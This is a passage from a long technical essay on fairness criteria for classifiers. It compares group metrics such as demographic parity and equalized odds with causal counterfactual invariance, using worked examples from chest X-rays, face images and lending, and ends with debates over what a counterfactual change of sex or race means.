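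Lohaus and Kleindessner (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that deep networks often learn to meet demographic parity by using a person's race or gender, which developers may not intend. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover the attribute from the network's internal state. Equal group rates are therefore no evidence that a network has stopped using the attribute.

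### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. In the threshold example, group 0 has 200 ill patients and a true positive rate of 80%, while group 1 has 100 ill patients and a rate of 60%. Raising group 1's rate to 80% closes the gap and finds 20 more ill patients. Lowering group 0's rate to 60% also closes the gap but misses 40 more. Setting both rates to 70% closes it too, finding 10 more ill patients in group 1 and missing 20 more in group 0.

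In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) define levelling down as making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They argue that it results from the usual instruction to equalise a rate while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Changing the predictions the classifier is least sure of loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these predictions. The most accurate solution therefore tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's, even though lowering the second group's rate does not help the first group.

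In image classification, fairness methods may harm every group. Zietlow and colleagues tested existing methods on CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute and 13 different labels. The methods reduced the gaps, but every one lowered accuracy for the worse-off group, and all but one lowered true positive rates. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a large network makes almost no errors on its training images, so the error rates there are already equal and a fairness constraint has little to correct. Making the network worse overall can still narrow the gap on new images, because a classifier that guesses at random has equal rates in both groups.

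Their own method added synthetic faces to the training set. With 10,000 training images and results averaged over 32 labels, it raised accuracy in the worse-off group from 85.68% to 85.93% but widened the gap in true positive rates from 23.18 to 25.00 percentage points. A developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would have picked the one that was less accurate for the worse-off group.

Poor tuning could explain some of these results, but Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned each method separately on seven image datasets and still found levelling down. One method, GapReg, adds a penalty for group gaps during training. On CelebA, with wavy hair as the label, it raised the equalized-odds score from 81.91 to 93.94 (100 means no gap), while accuracy in the worse-off group fell from 83.76% to 83.17%. Some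 people would accept that small loss for the sake of equality, but the fairness score alone does not show it. On test data, GapReg left both groups worse off on five of the seven datasets. By the same classification, randomly altering the training images, a standard technique with no fairness objective, left both groups better off on all seven, although its equalized-odds score on CelebA was slightly lower than the ordinary classifier's.

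Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the losses that equalized odds imposes, because they give decision makers a reason to collect better data. A lender that has to classify every group as poorly as the hardest one loses money until it improves its data on that group. This argument is more convincing for lending than for medicine, where patients bear much of the harm. Even in the credit data, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid them.

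Mittelstadt and colleagues accept group metrics as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, but they object to using them to choose models and propose setting a minimum rate that every group must reach. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise consider minimum recall more clinically relevant than equal recall. A minimum can also mislead, since a classifier that always predicts "yes" has perfect recall in every group. Anyone who reports a gap should at least include each group's true and false positive rates.

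### Two explanations for the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the label and the sensitive attribute. For a yes-or-no classifier and two groups, this distribution consists of eight proportions, which can be calculated from the table's four counts per group. Demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds are all oblivious, so they don't account for what the images show or how the classifier uses them.

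This is a considerable practical strength, because an auditor can test a commercial system without seeing its code or training data, and without a causal model or generated images. Two auditors with the same test set will get the same numbers, even if they disagree about what sex or race causes. Tan and colleagues left counterfactual fairness out of their comparison because it usually assumes a causal graph, which most datasets lack.

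The drawback is that an oblivious criterion cannot distinguish between situations with the same statistics. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show how much this matters. In both, a score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and A and Y are coded as −1 and 1.

In the record scenario, group membership A is correlated with repayment, and applicants who will repay tend to have better financial records. The record is related to A only through repayment. The most accurate score is the record plus A, so it gives applicants a bonus for belonging to group 1. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is the record alone.

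In the wealth scenario, A affects wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is wealth, but it violates equalized odds. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is wealth minus A, which lowers the scores of applicants in group 1.

| Scenario | Applicant | A | Most accurate score | Equalized-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | record of 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
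| Record | record of 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wealth | wealth of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wealth | wealth of 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the record scenario, the most accurate score looks like profiling because it differs between two people with the same record. In the wealth scenario, the most accurate score is the same for equally wealthy people, but the equalized-odds score differs between them.

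Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that Y, A and the two scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. In each, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay. Among those who repay, the most accurate score centres on 2 in group 1 and 0 in group −1. Among those who default, it centres on 0 in group 1 and −2 in group −1. If the most accurate score fails an oblivious test in one scenario, it must therefore fail that test in the other.

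Group-specific thresholds have the same ambiguity. In both scenarios, the most accurate score equals the equalized-odds score plus A, so a lender can use it and still satisfy equalized odds by setting the threshold at 1 for group 1 and −1 for group −1. These thresholds cancel the bonus for group membership in the record scenario, but require applicants in group 1 to be richer in the wealth scenario. Hardt and colleagues compare the thresholds in the wealth scenario to affirmative action and consider them reasonable, because they move the burden of uncertain predictions from the protected group to the lender.

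Observing the features doesn't show which scenario is true either. If a dataset contained A, the record and the wealth of every applicant, with wealth always equal to the record plus A, both causal stories would still fit. Similarly, the two equations for the one-pixel image predicted the same data but gave different counterfactuals. A causal criterion can distinguish the record scenario from the wealth scenario only after someone has decided, on other grounds, which is true. Hardt and colleagues conclude that an oblivious test can't prove a predictor fair or unfair, and they recommend using such tests to find problems for people who know the field to investigate.

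## When one criterion implies the other

The record and wealth scenarios showed that an auditor can't use a group criterion to tell which causal story is true. But once the auditor has chosen a causal story, counterfactual invariance often implies a particular group criterion. Veitch and colleagues proved which criterion it implies under which causal graph.

### From invariance to equal rates

An invariant classifier's output depends only on the part of the image that A does not affect. The output can therefore differ between groups only if that part does, and the graph shows whether that part can differ.

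Two variables in a graph can be associated if a path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable on the path fixed usually blocks the path. The exception is a common effect, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A common effect blocks the path unless it is held fixed. The picture editor opened such a path by keeping only photographs of people smiling or wearing makeup.

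In what Veitch and colleagues call the anti-causal graph, the label causes the image, as when pneumonia clouds a lung. The unaffected part and A are then connected only through the label:

unaffected part ← Y ↔ A

The double arrow stands for an association between Y and A that comes from a common cause or from selection. Holding Y fixed blocks the path, so an invariant classifier's output is independent of A among patients with the same label, which is equalized odds. Demographic parity generally fails because the path is open when Y is not held fixed.

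In the hospital's table of 1,000 chest X-rays, equalized odds holds and demographic parity fails, as one would expect from an invariant classifier. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which an accurate classifier must find at different rates in men and women.

In the causal-direction graph, the image causes the label. If A and Y also have a common cause U, the path is

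unaffected part → Y ← U → A

Here Y is a common effect, so the path is blocked unless someone holds Y fixed. An invariant classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity but generally violates equalized odds. Suppose one archive has only photographs of men, labeled by strict annotators, and another has only photographs of women, labeled by lenient ones. In each archive, a third of the faces have a broad smile, a third a slight smile and a third none. The strict annotators label only broad smiles as smiling, while the lenient ones include slight smiles too. A classifier that detects only broad smiles outputs "smiling" for a third of each group, but its true positive rate is 100% for men and 50% for women.

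Selection on the label reverses the result. Suppose A and Y have no common cause, but both affect whether an image enters the dataset (S):

unaffected part → Y → S ← A

The path is open because every image in the dataset has been selected, and holding Y fixed blocks it. For example, if annotators label 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men friendly-looking, and an invariant classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of the faces labelled friendly and 10% of the others, then 45% of each group receives a positive prediction. If an editor then discards half of the men labelled friendly, the men's rate falls to 25 out of 75, or 33%, while the true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 10% for both groups.

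| Direction | Source of the association between A and Y | Invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes image | Common cause or selection | Equalized odds |
| Image causes label | Common cause, no selection | Demographic parity |
| Image causes label | Selection, no common cause | Equalized odds, if the association is purely spurious |

An association is purely spurious if, given A and the part of the image that A does not affect, the rest of the image adds no information about the label Y. Without this condition, A could also influence Y through the features it changes, and holding Y fixed would open that path.

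Fawkes and Evans generalise the theorem by showing that an invariant classifier's output is independent of A conditional on any set of variables that accounts for the confounding between A and the output. For example, if the hospital is the only common cause of patients' race and the look of their X-rays, an invariant classifier must have equal positive rates across races within each hospital, but its overall rates may differ by race.

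### Photo labels and diagnoses

One way to decide whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label is to imagine retouching the image. Painting a white patch onto an X-ray would not give the patient pneumonia, so if the label comes from a laboratory test, the disease causes the image. Retouching a portrait could change how friendly annotators find the face, so in that case the image causes the label. By similar reasoning, Castro and colleagues treat the outlines that experts draw on a scan as caused by the image.

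A "smiling" label fits the causal-direction graph in that it records an annotator's opinion of the photograph, but it also stands for something the person was doing before the photograph was taken. Jung and colleagues draw the label as a cause of part of the image. This seems the better choice as long as annotators rarely make mistakes, and under it we would expect an invariant smile classifier to satisfy equalized odds. For labels such as "friendly-looking", which record only the annotators' opinion, we would expect an invariant classifier to satisfy demographic parity, provided that nobody has selected the photographs by label.

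Makar and D'Amour (2022) argue in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that pneumonia fits the anti-causal graph. The disease causes the abnormal findings and looks much the same in men and women, so a classifier could plausibly recover the signs of disease without using sex. They contrast this with heart conditions on an electrocardiogram, which look very different in children and adults. If age is the sensitive attribute, the signs of disease are hard to separate from the signs of age.

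They also give a practical reason to want equalized odds in the anti-causal case. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates for ill and healthy patients in each group. If these rates don't differ between groups, the overall rate doesn't depend on how the ill patients are divided between them. The classifier in the table makes 130 errors in 1,000, or 13%. Its error rate would still be 13% at a hospital where the share of ill patients is also 30% but most of them belong to group 1, provided the disease looked the same there.

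Many chest X-ray datasets take their labels from radiologists' reports, which Castro and colleagues discuss as a less obvious case. If the report records only what the radiologist saw, the image causes the label. If the radiologist also relied on blood tests and symptoms, the label is closer to the disease itself. The same images and labels could then call for demographic parity under one of these assumptions and equalized odds under the other. Jones and Glocker conclude that every bias metric relies on causal assumptions about the dataset, even when its formula contains no causal terms.

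Diagnosis can also violate the anti-causal graph in a way that the label does not show. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* describes a presentation disparity, in which doctors diagnose one group later, so the same disease looks more severe in that group. Suppose an invariant classifier finds 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If two thirds of the ill patients in group 0 have severe cases, but only one third in group 1 do, the true positive rate is 80% for group 0 and 70% for group 1. This gap comes from the timing of the scans, and no patient's result would change if their group changed.

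### Three equivalences and their assumptions

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes three situations in which a group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual invariance.

| Source of bias | Their example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes the police record, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
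| Selection on the label | Disease and socioeconomic status both affect who has lab work on file | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | Finances and group membership both affect who becomes a bank's customer | Calibration |

Calibration means that, among cases with the same prediction, each group has the same share of positive labels. The hospital's classifier is not calibrated, because 160 of its 190 positive predictions in group 0 are correct (84%), compared with 80 of 120 in group 1 (67%).

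The path rules explain all three results. With measurement error, the recorded label is a common effect of the true outcome and A, as with the strict and lenient annotators, so it blocks the path between A and the unaffected part. With selection on the label, holding Y fixed blocks the path. With selection on predictors, A and the unaffected part are associated because both affect who enters the dataset. The unaffected part also affects the label, so holding it fixed removes the association between A and Y.

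Anthis and Veitch make these assumptions:

- Nothing in the model causes A, and A has no common cause with the image or the label.
- The association between A and the label is purely spurious.
- The graph is faithful, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly.
- The auditor knows enough of the graph to trace the paths.

The first assumption is reasonable for a table column that records sex at birth. Jung and colleagues argue that it fails for photographs, where hair length correlates with visible sex characteristics without being caused by them. The converse depends on faithfulness, which guarantees that if a classifier uses a feature that A affects, this shows up in the relevant statistics. This guarantee no longer holds when a developer adjusts a model until the rates match, because the developer may be creating an exact cancellation on purpose.

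Anthis and Veitch illustrated the equivalences using Adult, an income-prediction dataset, with a simulated sensitive attribute. They introduced each bias artificially and measured the gaps of a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Gap in | With measurement error | With selection on the label | With selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
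| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each column, the gap that should vanish is close to zero and the others are much larger. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show how often real datasets have these graphs, because the researchers built the biases themselves.

The calibration result can also fail when a classifier outputs only "yes" or "no". Suppose the unaffected part of a loan application is either medium or good, with repayment rates of 60% and 90%, and the classifier approves both. If selection leaves group 0 with equal numbers of each, and group 1 with nine medium applications for every good one, then 75% of the approved applicants in group 0 repay, against 63% in group 1. The classifier is invariant but not calibrated, because the proof holds the whole unaffected part fixed, whereas a "yes" covers both medium and good applications. A score equal to the repayment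 probability, 60% or 90%, would avoid the problem.

### From equal rates to flipped predictions

Without faithfulness, we can infer much less from equal rates. Fawkes and Evans show this by sorting cases into four response types, according to what the classifier would output under each value of A. It could output "yes" either way, "no" either way, "yes" only if A = 1, or "yes" only if A = 0. Changing A changes the output only for the last two types.

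Their argument applies to the table of 1,000 X-rays, where equalized odds holds exactly. We assume that A does not affect the label, so an ill patient would still have been ill in the other group. We also assume that A is as good as random within each label class, so each of the four types is equally common in both groups.

Let s be the share of ill patients who get "yes" only if A = 1. In group 1, these patients and those who get "yes" either way make up the 80% with positive predictions. In group 0, the 80% consists of those who get "yes" either way and those who get "yes" only if A = 0, so this last share must also be s. That leaves 80% − s who always get "yes" and 20% − s who always get "no". No share can be negative, so s is at most 20%, and the share of ill patients whose predictions flip, 2s, is between 0 and 40%.

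For healthy patients, the positive rate is 10%, so 10% − s always get "yes" and 90% − s always get "no". Predictions flip for the remaining 2s. Since s is at most 10%, up to 20% of predictions flip.

| Response type | Ill, no flips | Ill, most flips | Healthy, no flips | Healthy, most flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 80% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 20% | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| "Yes" only if A = 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
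| "Yes" only if A = 0 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

There are 300 ill patients and 700 healthy ones, so the largest possible number of flips is 0.4 × 300 + 0.2 × 700 = 120 + 140 = 260. The classifier can satisfy equalized odds perfectly with any number of flips from 0 to 260. In the worst case, changing every patient's group would correct all 130 of the classifier's errors and turn 130 correct predictions into errors.

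The range narrows as the classifier becomes more accurate. If it made errors on 1% of the ill and 1% of the healthy patients in both groups, at most 2% of predictions could flip. With a positive rate of 50%, anywhere from none to all of the predictions could flip, as in the exclusive-or example. Fawkes and Evans prove that equal rates alone do not bound the number of flips. If A is not as good as random within each label class, even the limit of 260 no longer holds, because we cannot infer anything certain from the patients in one group about how those in the other would have fared.

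### How rare is exact invariance?

Fawkes and Evans use the same response types to prove that, in discrete models, an invariant function can almost never use a variable that A affects. They describe each model by the probabilities of its types. For a given function, the probability of a flip is a polynomial in these probabilities, and the function is invariant only where the polynomial equals zero. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. If the function uses any variable that A affects, there is a model in which changing A always changes that variable in a way that alters the output. The polynomial is not zero for that model, so the function is invariant only in a set of models with no volume.

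Fawkes and Evans similarly show that, among models in which the group criterion holds exactly, those with an invariant outcome have no volume. Faithfulness rests on the same kind of reasoning, since exact cancellations have no volume among all possible models. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern rarity within different sets of models. But someone who has trained a classifier to have equal rates is already working within the set where Fawkes and Evans's result applies.

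Makar and D'Amour avoid the conclusion that only constant image classifiers are invariant by assuming that a function can recover the signs of pneumonia exactly from the X-ray. This assumption is one of the exceptions to the result, which have zero volume in the space of causal models. It may still be reasonable, because real causal models are not drawn at random. Models that lack a particular arrow also have zero volume among all the models that allow it, yet causal graphs routinely leave arrows out. The result also covers only exact invariance, and a hospital may be satisfied with a classifier whose output rarely flips.

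Veitch and colleagues' experiments suggest that enforcing the right group criterion can reduce flips in practice. The researchers attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon clothing reviews, so that the suffix correlated with the rating. Swapping the suffixes gave exact counterfactuals. They then trained a language model with a penalty on differences between its output distributions for the two suffixes. A penalty that compared reviews with the same rating, as the anti-causal graph requires, reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. A penalty on the overall difference, which corresponds to demographic parity, lowered it to 2.8% at best and badly reduced accuracy.

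A repeat of the test on natural reviews swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the graph again made predictions more stable. On the anti-causal data, the demographic parity penalty made them less stable than no penalty, so choosing the wrong graph can do harm.

These experiments used text, and the meaningless suffixes were easy for a network to ignore. A sensitive attribute can't be separated as cleanly from the rest of a face. Lohaus and Kleindessner found that image networks trained for demographic parity often achieved it by using the sensitive attribute. Equal rates are a sensible training target when the graph is credible, but a developer still has to test the finished classifier on counterfactual images to learn how often its predictions flip.

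### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly the same. They assume that the latent variables (the noise terms and other hidden causes) are independent of A. A counterfactually fair predictor is in effect a function of the latent variables, so its predictions are also independent of A, as demographic parity requires.

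The proof of the converse starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and defines its output as the latent variable. The new predictor returns this variable. Changing the protected attribute A does not change a latent variable, so the prediction stays the same and the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva accepts the first argument for one simple graph, in which A and independent noise cause X and the predictor uses only the noise. The argument fails in other graphs, including the anti-causal one, where the disease is a hidden cause of the image and is correlated with A. Rosenblatt and Witter suggest using demographic parity to test for counterfactual fairness. In the X-ray example, an invariant classifier would fail this test because of its 14-point gap in positive predictions.

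Silva's main objection is to the converse. He considers a measurement X that follows a bell curve in each group, and a predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person is above or below their own group's average. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether a person's prediction would change with A depends on ρ, the correlation between the values of X that the same person would have under A = 0 and A = 1. Take someone with a score of 2:

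| ρ | Score if A had been different |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 |
| −1 | exactly −2 |

Nobody observes both values for one person, so no data can determine ρ. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Anyone who uses a common equation such as X = A + U implicitly assumes that ρ is 1, because the equation gives each person the same noise under both values of A. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions. He calls Rosenblatt and Witter's mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause.

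The exclusive-or example shows the mistake. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat the output itself as a latent variable that A doesn't affect, so the predictor would count as fair even though changing A flips every output.

They do acknowledge earlier work showing that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness under a given causal model. They consider the case where one has only a predictor and may build any causal model around it. Silva is right that this doesn't make the criteria equivalent, since the definition of counterfactual fairness refers to the process that actually produced the data. But the construction does expose a weakness in audits. If a company may choose its own causal model and nobody checks it, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can pass as counterfactually fair.

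Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law school data and two other datasets. Two simple methods for demographic parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three methods based on Kusner and colleagues' paper. One of the simple methods rescales predictions so that every group has the same average and spread, much like the predictor in Silva's counterexample. But one of the three methods based on Kusner and colleagues' paper was fairness through unawareness, which that paper had argued against, so the comparison is weaker evidence against counterfactual fairness than it seems.

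### Splitting an error gap by its causes

A causal model can help explain why a group criterion fails, even when that criterion is not equivalent to invariance. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim divide a gap in error rates into three components. Their example uses COMPAS, with race as A, and considers a White defendant who does not reoffend.

The direct component is the change in the risk of a false positive if the classifier received "Black" as the defendant's race but all other inputs stayed the same. The indirect component is the change if race stayed the same but the number of prior convictions became what it would have been for a Black defendant who does not reoffend. For the spurious component, they imagine both White and Black non-reoffenders as White and compare their predictions. Any remaining difference must come from characteristics that race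 does not cause but that correlate with it, such as age in their model. With 0 for White and 1 for Black, the decomposition is

gap(0→1) = direct(0→1) − indirect(1→0) − spurious(1→0)

The indirect and spurious terms have minus signs because they measure the opposite change, from Black to White. The equation holds for any classifier and any causal model.

Because the components can have opposite signs, reducing the total can make one of them worse. In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained an ordinary classifier with a gap of −0.476 in false positive rates, then a constrained one with half that gap, −0.238. Accuracy stayed at 90.4%, but the direct component rose from 0.381 to 0.620. The sum of the indirect and spurious components, which is the total minus the direct component, stayed at about −0.86. The gap shrank because direct discrimination in the opposite direction increased. When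 they instead halved each component separately, the gap was again −0.238, but the direct component fell to 0.191 and accuracy was 90.1%.

If an image classifier receives only pixels, the gap in its error rates between groups has no direct component. The indirect component comes from features that the protected attribute A affects, such as the jawline, and the spurious component comes from features that merely correlate with A, such as hair length. If jawlines made a smile classifier miss 5% more of men's smiles and short hair made it miss 5% fewer, the two effects would cancel, and the classifier would satisfy equality of opportunity without being counterfactually invariant. An invariant classifier has no indirect component, so any gap in its error rates must come from features that merely correlate with A.

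Estimating the components requires a causal graph, and sometimes the graph is not enough. In the COMPAS model, Zhang and Bareinboim could not estimate the direct component for a classifier that used race, demographic characteristics and prior convictions, because prior convictions affect reoffending and no set of the other variables could block the resulting non-causal path. They had to drop prior convictions as an input. They then trained a classifier to have almost no direct component, and it was 72.1% accurate, compared with 73.7% for one that used all the inputs and had nearly equal false positive rates. For photographs, an auditor would also have to measure features such as jawline and hair length before applying the method, because the formula requires named variables rather than pixels.

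## Deciding what should change in a counterfactual image

An auditor who wants to know whether a smile classifier depends on sex must first list the visible features that would change if the person's sex were different. This list is an informal causal model, and the auditor has to supply it because it can't be derived from the photographs.

### Hair, beards and lighting

Age and grey hair are the easiest case. In the causal graph of Dash and colleagues, making a face older may turn its hair grey, but dyeing someone's hair grey does not change their age. An auditor who ages faces but always keeps the hair dark tests only how the classifier responds to wrinkles.

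Denton and colleagues altered faces with an image generator that used no causal graph. The generator changes whatever accompanied an attribute in the training photographs, so changing a face's age often also changed its hair colour, for example to grey, or made it bald. They considered these changes appropriate. But adding or removing makeup with the same method sometimes altered hair length or a beard, which makeup doesn't affect. They warn against interpreting either result as causal. The auditor therefore has to decide which features should change and can't leave that to the generator.

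It is harder to decide whether facial hair should change. Jung and colleagues count a beard as part of what sex means in a photograph. Sex largely determines whether someone can grow a beard, but many men shave. A woman's male counterfactual could therefore be bearded or clean-shaven, and a careful audit would include both. Denton and colleagues say that a beard may correlate strongly with a gender identity but neither constitutes it nor follows from it. The two positions are compatible if the first is about bodies and the second is about identities, which is a reason to define the attribute before deciding which features should change.

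Whether hair length should change depends on when the imagined change of sex takes place. If a long-haired woman became a man at the moment the shutter opened, her hair would still be long, as in Jung and colleagues' version. If she had been male from birth, she would have grown up as a boy and would probably have worn her hair shorter. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains why tests of discrimination rarely use the second kind of change. Someone who had been another race from birth might never have applied for the job. Similarly, a woman who had been male from birth might never have posed for the photograph.

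A face can look dark in a picture because of skin colour or lighting. Skin colour doesn't cause the lighting, so the lighting should stay fixed when skin colour is changed. (If the camera adjusts its exposure to the subject, though, exposure is a descendant of skin colour.) Dash and colleagues' results show that brightening a picture is no substitute for changing the skin. They tested a classifier that predicts whether annotators would call a face attractive. Giving faces black hair and pale skin changed 18% of the predictions, and 94% of those changes were towards "attractive". Black hair alone had a much weaker effect. Brightening the whole picture changed 19% of the predictions, but about equally in both directions, so an auditor who used brightness as a stand-in for skin colour would have missed the preference for pale skin.

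### One face, two verdicts

Two auditors could edit the same photograph of a woman with long hair and a narrow jaw differently, depending on how they define the attribute being changed. An auditor who defines it as physical sex would broaden her jaw but leave her hair long. An auditor who defines it as gender, including social presentation, would also shorten her hair to match how men in her society usually wear it.

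Suppose classifier P gives the faint smile a score of 0.4, adds 0.2 for long hair and outputs "smiling" if the total is above 0.5. Classifier Q gives the smile 0.6, subtracts 0.2 for a broad jaw, adds 0.2 for short hair and uses the same threshold.

| Picture | Score from P | Output of P | Score from Q | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | smiling | 0.6 | smiling |
| Broad jaw, long hair | 0.6 | smiling | 0.4 | not smiling |
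| Broad jaw, short hair | 0.4 | not smiling | 0.6 | smiling |

On this face, P passes the first auditor's test but fails the second's. Q fails the first but passes the second, because the effects of jaw and hair cancel when both change. Changing more features therefore does not necessarily make the test stricter.

The choice of what to hold fixed also matters in research on human decisions. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. He found no preference distinguishable from zero when he held the candidates' other traits equal across groups, but he did find one when he let those traits differ between groups as they do in society. Leavitt argues that both are causal effects, since each compares how the same voter would respond to two candidates, and that choosing between them means taking a position on what a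 racial category is.

### Recorded, self-reported and perceived attributes

The recorded attribute is the value in the dataset's column for sex or race. It may be self-reported, like the race of the patients in Gichoya and colleagues' study, or perceived, like the "Male" label in CelebA, which annotators assigned by looking at the photographs. A person's self-reported attribute can differ from the one an annotator perceives.

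Physical sex and perceived sex also call for different causal models. Physical sex precedes the photograph and affects what it shows, while perceived sex comes afterwards, when an annotator judges the photograph. If annotators relied partly on hair length when they labelled someone "Male", a counterfactual image that changes perceived sex may need different hair, even if physical sex has no effect on hair. An auditor who takes the CelebA label as the attribute but uses a causal model of physical sex has confused the two attributes.

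Denton and colleagues and Dash and colleagues both used CelebA but declined to generate counterfactuals for its "Male" label. Denton and colleagues object that the label treats gender as binary and visible, which harms people who don't fit. CelebA also shows a narrow range of gender expression because its subjects are celebrities. An edit along the "Male" direction would therefore change several features that people conventionally read as signs of gender, and publishing the results could suggest that men and women should look that way. Denton and colleagues recommend editing only observable characteristics, such as facial hair. Dash and colleagues avoid the label because social perceptions of gender are inconsistent, which makes it difficult to draw an unbiased causal graph for it.

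These are good reasons not to trust an edit learned from the label, but an auditor who has to report on sex discrimination still needs a result for sex as a whole, and tests of separate features may not provide one. On the face above, classifier Q changes its output when only the jaw changes, but not when only the hair changes (the score rises to 0.8) or when both change. Jung and colleagues state which features belong to sex, which allows the auditor to test them together.

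### Which differences matter in a medical image

Medical imaging researchers often worry that a network encodes patients' demographics, meaning that someone could infer a patient's sex or race from the numbers the network computes before it gives an answer. Petersen and colleagues explain why forbidding such encoding differs from requiring counterfactual invariance.

If the numbers are statistically independent of group membership, so is any prediction computed from them. Demographic parity must then hold, which forces errors when a disease is more common in one group. In the hospital example, 40% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 are ill. If both groups get positive predictions at the same rate r, the error rate is at least |r − 40%| in group 0 and at least |r − 20%| in group 1, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

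A milder requirement is that the numbers be independent of group membership among patients with the same diagnosis. This implies equalized odds, but it also requires the whole distribution of risk scores to match across groups, which can be harmful. Petersen and colleagues consider a group in which more tissue obscures the relevant part of the image. A good model should be less confident about those patients, but the requirement rules this out.

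Counterfactual invariance allows predictions to correlate with sex. In theory, an invariant model stays invariant at a new hospital, whereas a network that does not reveal group membership in one dataset may reveal it in another.

It is hard to say what the counterfactual image should show. Petersen and colleagues draw a deliberately simple graph in which birth sex affects the image through anatomy and physiology, gender, lifestyle and disease. Following every path would turn a woman's chest X-ray into a typical man's, with a different torso, different organ sizes and perhaps a different presentation of the disease. It would also change how much the model could use correlates of sex such as body-mass index. Following only some paths requires a reason for each choice, and usually measurements that the hospital doesn't have.

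Sometimes a model serves patients better by using age or sex. Organ sizes vary with both, and brains shrink with age. In an invented example, a typical brain has a volume of 1,200 ml at age 50 and 1,100 ml at age 80, and ageing reduces everyone's volume by the same amount. An 80-year-old with a volume of 1,110 ml would then have had 1,210 ml at age 50.

| Rule for suspecting disease | Result at 80 | Result at 50 |
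|---|---|---|
| Volume below 1,120 ml | suspected | not suspected |
| More than 50 ml below the typical volume for the patient's age | not suspected | not suspected |

The first rule ignores age, so it raises a false alarm and fails the counterfactual test. The second rule passes, but a network can apply it only by inferring the patient's age from the scan. The car insurer similarly used race to subtract the effect of race on the preference for red cars. So banning a network from encoding age could prevent it from being invariant to age.

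Petersen and colleagues add that a network may learn the physiological differences relevant to a task as differences of degree, without sorting patients into categories. This could help nonbinary or mixed-race patients, whom the usual categories fit badly. They call this view idealised, but cite evidence that a network trained only to predict disease encodes much less demographic information than one trained to predict demographics. They conclude that encoding an attribute is not inherently unfair, and that researchers should judge models by how well they predict for different groups.

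### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

All these choices assume that sex or race is separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption. Causal graphs require modularity, which means that one can alter any arrow without changing the rest. They argue that social categories don't work this way, using religion as their first example. A graph might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Modularity would then let us send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same other effects. But attending Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so the relation is constitutive, like that between hydrogen and water, rather than causal.

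Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal analysis treats choice of department as an effect of sex and holds it fixed to find the direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. If sex were only a bodily trait, like attached earlobes, rejecting someone for it might be irrational or unkind, but it would not be the distinctive wrong we call discrimination.

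In photographs, long hair may be part of the category "woman" rather than an effect or a mere correlate of being one. Better image editing would not solve this problem. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the problem is not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same may make sense only if race is a set of biological traits, a view they call scientifically outdated.

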